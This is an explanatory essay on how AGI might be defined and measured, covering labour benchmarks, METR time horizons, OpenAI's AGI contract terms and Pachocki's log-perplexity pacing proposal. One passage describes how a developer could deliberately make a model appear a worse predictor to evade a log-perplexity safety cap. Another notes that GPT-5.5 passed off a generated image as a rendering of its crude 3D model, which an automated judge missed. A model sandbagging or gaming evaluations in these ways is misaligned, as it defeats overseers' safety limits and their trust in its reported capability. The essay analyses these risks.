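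The leading model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a later score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. The experts therefore preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's, so "outperform" seems fair for these tasks. The judgments are somewhat noisy, since two experts agree only 71% of the time. They are also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

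A more serious weakness is that each prompt contains the full context and the model submits its work only once. A real account manager may have to find out what the client wants, or learn from a colleague that this client always gets a discount. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models did worse when the prompts left out context. They also excluded work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. A smaller flaw, noted by Brand and Burnham, is that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

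GDPval also covers too small a share of paid work. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total American wages. A machine could therefore get a perfect score on GDPval without coming close to being able to do "most" paid work.

The Remote Labor Index is more realistic in one respect, because most of its projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the original test, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, but the projects it passed were worth only 1.2% of the total value, so here too the result depends on whether one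 counts projects or money.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also had a better setup than the first agents, which had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer models had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The setup therefore explains some of the rise from 2.5%, but probably not most of it, since Opus 4.8 had a similar setup and scored about half as much as Fable 5.

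Human evaluators make the test expensive, so the center tried an automated judge. After calibration on older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss a problem. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and then produced an attractive picture with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which requires the same computer skills that the AI workers lack. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress between human evaluations.

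The Remote Labor Index is also a biased sample of remote work. Evaluators have to be able to see or hear the results in a web browser, so the index contains a lot of design, video and audio work, and no back-end programming. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require working with clients, such as tutoring, or in a team. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both scores are estimates of how well AI does paid computer work, and they differ this much because of the choice of sample.

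Agents' Last Exam covers more kinds of work, with tasks from 55 fields. The agent controls a virtual computer and has to produce a file that a script can check against an expert's version. Some mistakes reduce the score to zero, such as writing instructions for a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. With partial credit, it averaged about 65% on the easiest group, so it often did much of a job without finishing it. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work on the command line. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, which they attributed mainly to missing professional knowledge.

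Scripts are cheaper and more consistent than human judges, but they restrict what the test can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because no script could check it, but would accept a task to reproduce an existing game exactly. Much professional work resembles the rejected task, since a game designer is paid partly to decide what the game should be.

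Brand and Burnham expect machines that score high on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be useful in practice, but not to replace whole jobs. They think professionals would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. A machine could therefore do very well on all three benchmarks and still not meet the charter's definition, if "highly autonomous" is read strictly.

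### How to read a time horizon

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures how long a task can be before a model is likely to fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a predicted success rate near 100% for short tasks and near zero for long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

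In a hypothetical example, each doubling of task length halves agent A's odds of success and divides agent B's by four.

| Human time for the task | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

Both agents have a 50% time horizon of four hours, but A's 80% horizon is one hour and B's is two. B is therefore the better choice for reliability on short tasks, and A is better for attempting a difficult task that either agent would probably fail. At 99% reliability, A's horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

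A time horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take people four hours. The agent itself usually works for less time, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

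In the data that METR released in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then became faster and harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revisits her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks, and only a few long ones remained to show where it would fail. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

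METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons, however, rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out.

A time horizon twice as long does not show that a model is twice as capable, because multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always add the same amount of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

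Measuring capability by time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. This holds reasonably well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails for the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on METR's software tasks therefore doesn't show how much of the economy's work a model can do.

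METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in a day. An experienced employee who knows the project would get more done. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI with the horizons that people extrapolate for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is not entirely fair to METR, because others obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the conversion may explain part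 of the gap. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly three years of progress at the old rate.

METR has started to include messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Wiblin (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. METR's trend is a good guide to automation, with a delay of a few years, if the gap closes about as fast as horizons grow, but the delay could be much longer if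 messy work depends on something models do not learn from practice on checkable tasks.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected who would profit from it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI repeated its charter's definition of AGI when it explained this arrangement. The vagueness of "most economically valuable work" in that definition became a commercial risk, since OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing the declaration.

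In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This test is easier to apply than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than the ability to do human work. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that replaces few workers, and a machine that could do every job would fail the test if competition kept its price close to its cost.

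In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not include a test for the panel to apply, so the experts would have had to decide for themselves what "outperform" and "most" meant, with a great deal of money depending on the result.

They never had to do so, because a later revision removed the trigger. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI had already begun to emphasize the term less. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April focused more on the present and less on a future AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

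### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman made that remark on September 3, 2026, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He thought it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the charter's definition, but Brockman did not claim that Astra met it. Siegler thinks OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term, since nobody had ever agreed on a definition.

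Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* collected replies from three researchers, each of whom had a different property in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Like the *Levels of AGI* grid, he separates generality from performance. He counts the early models as AGI because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even if the results were not very good.

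Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness does not think today's systems are truly intelligent. He says a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason much better, a standard that no person meets either. His view is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a reasonable objection to calling Astra creative. Under the charter's definition, though, it counts partly in Astra's favor, because a worker who produces the same results in less time outperforms the slower one, and most paid work requires no more creativity than Goertzel has.

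None of the three replies therefore settles whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Astra can operate browsers, spreadsheets and engineering software through the same screen that a person uses. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Mia Glaese, a researcher at OpenAI, told the briefing that she expected people to delegate more complex work while "directing the work at a much higher level", which means a person would still manage what Astra does.

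Astra probably outperforms professionals on many well-specified tasks, since GPT-5.2 Pro already did so on GDPval in February. Outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" is a much larger claim. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not support it. He was right on the charter's ordinary meaning, because a large share of paid work is physical and the launch results concern work on a computer.

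A defender of the claim could limit it to computer work, which would be a different but reasonable definition. The best published results for whole projects, 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index and 24% on Agents' Last Exam, predate Astra's release. Astra may score well above these, since it far surpassed earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. But to do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, it would have to more than triple Fable 5's 15.8%, and clients would have to accept the work without anyone fixing it first.

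## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Freelance projects and grid games test finished AI systems. Developers also use a simpler measure long before a system is finished, which is how well its model predicts text. Some researchers think this comes closer to intelligence itself. The language model inside a system like Astra starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. *Post-training* then teaches it to reason, act and assist.

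Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process: training a "compressor" on a very large body of data. A compressor is a program that makes files smaller. Pachocki uses the word because predicting data well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent.

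### Why predicting is the same as compressing

Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud, rain or snow once a day. Two bits can distinguish four reports. But if the station and its readers expect sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each, they can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. Sun then takes one bit, cloud takes two, and rain and snow take three each, for an average of 1.75 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can do better on average if the expectations are right. The ideal code for an event of probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits long.

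A better forecaster would shorten the messages further. If today's weather lets her predict tomorrow's with 90% confidence, and she is right, the report needs only about 0.15 bits, provided the station encodes many reports together. Conversely, anyone who gives snow a three-bit code is in effect assigning it a probability of one eighth.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for data from an unknown source. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with simpler environments, and combines the programs' predictions of what comes next. Solomonoff proved that if any computable process generates the data, the predictor's total expected error stays finite however long the sequence runs, so its predictions become almost as good as those of someone who knows the process. No computer can run this predictor.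 Hutter's AIXI is essentially the same predictor with a rule for choosing actions.

In 2006 Hutter began offering prize money for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia, arguing that doing it well takes much of what we call intelligence. The size of the decompression program counts toward the compressed size, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. Today's large language models would do badly under this rule because they are far bigger than the extract. Tests of language models don't count the model's size, and guard against memorization by using text that was not in the training data.

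The harder step in the argument is from predicting text to knowing about the world. Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor at OpenAI, has illustrated it with a detective novel. To predict the murderer's name just before the detective reveals it on the last page, a reader must have followed the clues. Predicting what follows "367 × 24 =" takes arithmetic, and predicting the next line of a computer program takes some grasp of what the program is for. On this view, a model that predicts all kinds of text well must have learned a lot about the things people write about.

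Predicting text well requires knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will use that knowledge to give the best answer, because text also records people's mistakes. Given the first half of a weak student's exam paper, the best predictor continues with wrong answers, even if it could work out the right ones. Good prediction also doesn't give a model goals, which is why Legg and Hutter thought a test of prediction alone leaves out part of intelligence.

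### Log-perplexity by hand

Language models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of how well they do this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the model's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The surprise is zero if the model was certain of the right token and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average surprise is the *cross-entropy loss*, also known as *log-perplexity* or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

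The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: surprise | Model B: probability | Model B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| **Log-perplexity (average)** | | **2.30** | | **1.61** |

*Perplexity* is the number *e* raised to this average, which gives 10 for model A and 5 for model B. The AI company ZeroEntropy describes a perplexity of 10 as the uncertainty of someone guessing among ten equally likely options. It puts the perplexity of strong modern models at 5 to 10 on varied text. Code is more repetitive, so perplexity on code can be much lower. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely choices per token, and 0.76 to about 2.1.

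That seemingly small improvement adds up over a long text. A compressed file would be about 16% smaller. For a passage of 100 tokens, the better model would typically assign the actual wording a probability about 3.3 million (*e*^15) times as high.

Even a perfect predictor couldn't anticipate every name and comment in code, because programmers choose some of them arbitrarily. Log-perplexity therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable surprise, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only a quarter. Log-perplexity in nats is not necessarily a ratio scale for intelligence, even though it is one for surprise.

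The average also gives very little weight to the passages that make the argument about world models persuasive. If a model becomes so much better at following clues that it gives the murderer's name a probability of 90% instead of 10%, its log-perplexity on a novel of 100,000 tokens falls by about 0.00002, and predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it by more.

### Pachocki's proposal

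On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same data from its own codebase, which was held out of training.

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior to a specified degree. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

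Log-perplexity has advantages over the measures in the previous sections. It needs no human baseline or judges, and it can keep falling after models reach 100% on a benchmark. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is an excellent research tool, and notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

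But a limit also needs a threshold, and a perplexity value alone doesn't show where to set it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki recognizes this difficulty and also concedes that values are hard to compare between companies, that the lowest possible value is unknown, and that the measure leaves out progress made after pretraining.

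If intelligence is the ability to predict text, OpenAI's models hardly became more intelligent between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity barely changed over that period. Yet GPT-4 had scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, while a version of GPT-5.2 outperformed human professionals on GDPval. The definition therefore leaves out much of what improved.

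### The break in early 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new. The speedup depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

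The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Newer models may have trained on more code, in which case they would predict OpenAI's codebase better without having improved as much at everything else. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, provide some evidence against this. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured their log-perplexity on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and found that the three correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that code is a special case, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of those models did.

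Another concern, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. The switch could have made the trend before 2026 look too flat, because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces that are each harder to predict. It came too early to have caused the sudden fall in 2026. If it hid some real progress and the true rate before 2026 was 0.04 a year, the factor would drop from seven to about four. Small changes in the earlier rate have a large effect on the ratio because that rate is so close to zero.

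The break could also be real but temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI applied the accumulated research, used computing power that had become available in the meantime, and trained a few larger models in quick succession. If so, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas a lasting acceleration in research would keep it steep.

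Anthropic's data partly support gw's account. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, and Techkoll reports METR's comparison of it with OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's sudden progress was catching up. Some general acceleration is still possible, since Anthropic seems to have sped up too, without a comparable backlog.

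Benchmark results suggest that progress accelerated at a different time. METR finds no break in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which began in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes this acceleration mainly to OpenAI, whose scores began to rise about twice as fast that year. OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat at the time.

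In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest a way to reconcile benchmark scores with log-perplexity. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, so two models could predict the next token equally well while one gains much more from reasoning for thousands of tokens before it answers. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better reasoning until 2025 and mainly from better prediction afterward, benchmark scores could rise steadily while log-perplexity stayed flat and then fell. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. It seems reasonable, because models can reason at length on benchmarks but not when log-perplexity is measured.

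### What post-training adds

Kaplan's main objection is that log-perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists figures from his reply. The capability scores use AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
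|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while log-perplexity fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Among these four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 ranks first by log-perplexity but third by benchmark results.

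The table also contains evidence for Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer comparison because both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning. The better predictor of the two scored 10 points higher. Prediction seems to matter when post-training is similar, and Pachocki never suggested relying on log-perplexity alone.

Someone who equates intelligence with prediction could accept all of Kaplan's figures and deny that o3 is more intelligent than GPT-4o. This view fits Raschka's description of the stages, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. By this reasoning, o3 is like a student who gets much better results after learning to show her working, though her ability has not changed. But most people ask about a machine's intelligence because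 they want to know what it can do. If two systems have the same score and only one can solve a difficult problem, the score does not measure what they want to know. Similarly, giving a model a web browser or a calculator changes what it can do without changing its log-perplexity.

Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without better prediction. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with equal log-perplexity, the estimated rise is 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.

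If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap could improve their models only through post-training and longer reasoning. They would presumably put more effort into both, so progress could be faster than 52% of the uncapped speed. Larsen and colleagues think that current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan also worries that pushing developers toward reinforcement learning could make development more dangerous.

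### Comparing developers

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve next to OpenAI's, but according to oaoage, he believes only their slopes can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own code. A lower loss could mean a better model or merely more predictable code. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they trained on other parts of the same codebase and learned its style.

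Different tokenizers make log-perplexities hard to compare, even when two companies use the same text. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total surprise of 500 nats. One splits the file into 400 tokens and the other into 500, so their log-perplexities are 1.25 and 1.00. The second looks better only because it divides the same surprise among more tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this problem. Ivanov also adjusted his values for differences between tokenizers.

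The choice of text is harder to standardize. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, criticize reporting a single perplexity for a large mixture of text, and measure models separately on 546 kinds of English and code. If one model predicts legal documents better and another predicts software better, their ranking depends on how much of each the test contains. The choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure raises the same problem, but people can inspect the texts in a test and argue about their proportions.

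Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. They are more worried about cheating. A company that has to keep its model's log-perplexity above a limit has a reason to make the model look like a worse predictor than it is. In their example, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. A company could cheat less visibly by making its model give a probability of one in a trillion to one token in every 200. This would raise log-perplexity by about 0.14, enough to cancel nearly eleven months of OpenAI's progress at the 2026 rate.

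Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its predictions suddenly improve. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, and this could make the model worse at predicting the next token.

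## Whether intelligence is one quantity

Any overall score, such as log-perplexity, ranks all language models on a single scale. Skeptics deny that intelligence has such a scale. They think it is a collection of separate abilities, much as in Gardner's definition, so calling one machine more intelligent than another means nothing unless the ability is specified.

Those who deny that intelligence is one quantity argue that a person or machine can be strong in some abilities and very weak in others, as Henry Molaison was after his surgery and as GPT-5 was, with its strong mathematics and no long-term memory. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each ability is given. People's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate, but that may be a peculiarity of human brains and schooling, which engineers have no reason to reproduce. If so, "more intelligent" is a useful shorthand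 for comparing people but has no general meaning.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Skeptics can also appeal to a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, if every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average at cases they have not yet seen.

A town where each day is either sunny or rainy has eight possible three-day sequences. A forecaster sees the first two days and predicts the third. The rules "same as yesterday", "the opposite of yesterday" and "always rain" are each right for four of the eight sequences. No rule can do better, because whenever a rule is right for one sequence, it is wrong for the sequence with the same first two days and the opposite third day.

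It follows that no method is best at every possible problem, and that anything that learns successfully must rely on assumptions about the problems it will meet. Methods can still differ in how well they do on the problems that actually arise, because most of the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern to find. In a town where the weather stays the same three days out of four, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 75% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 25% of the time. Similarly, no compression program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, but ordinary programs shorten most documents easily.

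The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight. How much weight each environment gets depends on the choice of reference machine. The theorem rules out a ranking over all possible problems weighted equally, but there may still be one over the problems people care about.

### Are people specialists?

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, used the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as part of a broader argument against AGI as a goal. The paper argues that people call human intelligence general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and planning. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, but programs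 that are not especially hard to write play far better, so the paper concludes that he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one.

They would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and do not want human performance to be the standard.

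In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim about humans. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

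The answer is correct, but it proves less than they want. As with the theorem, nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern, so being unable to solve them is hardly a weakness. Generality also comes in degrees. A program that beats Carlsen at chess cannot cook dinner or learn bookkeeping, and he presumably could do both. That difference is what most people mean by "general", and it exists even though nobody is good at everything.

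Goldfeder and colleagues' more serious argument is that a system with limited resources has less effort for each task as it takes on more of them, so a specialist should do better. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which they say should not be asked to fold laundry as well. But effort on one task can also help with others, as learning to read helps a person make progress in both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure and hurts when they compete, so experiments are needed to find out which effect dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives an example on each side. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while language models trained on miscellaneous web text overtook the specialized programs for one language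 task after another.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence also has the problem of weights, since Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those with "utility" and leave others to decide how to measure it.

### Three quantities or three estimates?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that people who use the word "AGI" are not all talking about the same thing, and that three approaches to measuring it measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of one. The *Levels of AGI* grid measures performance on tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a profile of abilities with that of an educated adult, and Chollet measures efficiency in learning.

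The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the claim under a definition based on performance, but not under the *Levels of AGI* grid, the ten-ability scheme or Chollet's definition. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that machines have replaced workers. One author did all the scoring, and the paper recommends that others repeat it. The paper also draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that people will always disagree about how to apply certain words, such as "art", because the words express approval as well as describe. On that view, better evidence about machines will not end the dispute over AGI.

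A single scale may be possible even if "intelligence" has several definitions. Height, arm span and shoe size are different quantities, but anyone who knows one can make a good guess at the other two. If skill, speed of learning and usefulness at work rise and fall together from one system to the next, one number will predict all three reasonably well, and "more intelligent" will have a workable meaning. Researchers can measure whether they do, and psychologists have been making such measurements in people for more than a century.

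### The general factor in people

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. They often describe it using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. In people, this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

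When every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 55%, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. Four tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 62.5%, so fewer tests give a higher percentage even when the correlations are the same. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

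The general factor, *g*, predicts school results, job performance and health. It is also stable, in that versions extracted from two independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Psychologists disagree about what it consists of. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Both thought that having more *g* causes people to do better on many tests.

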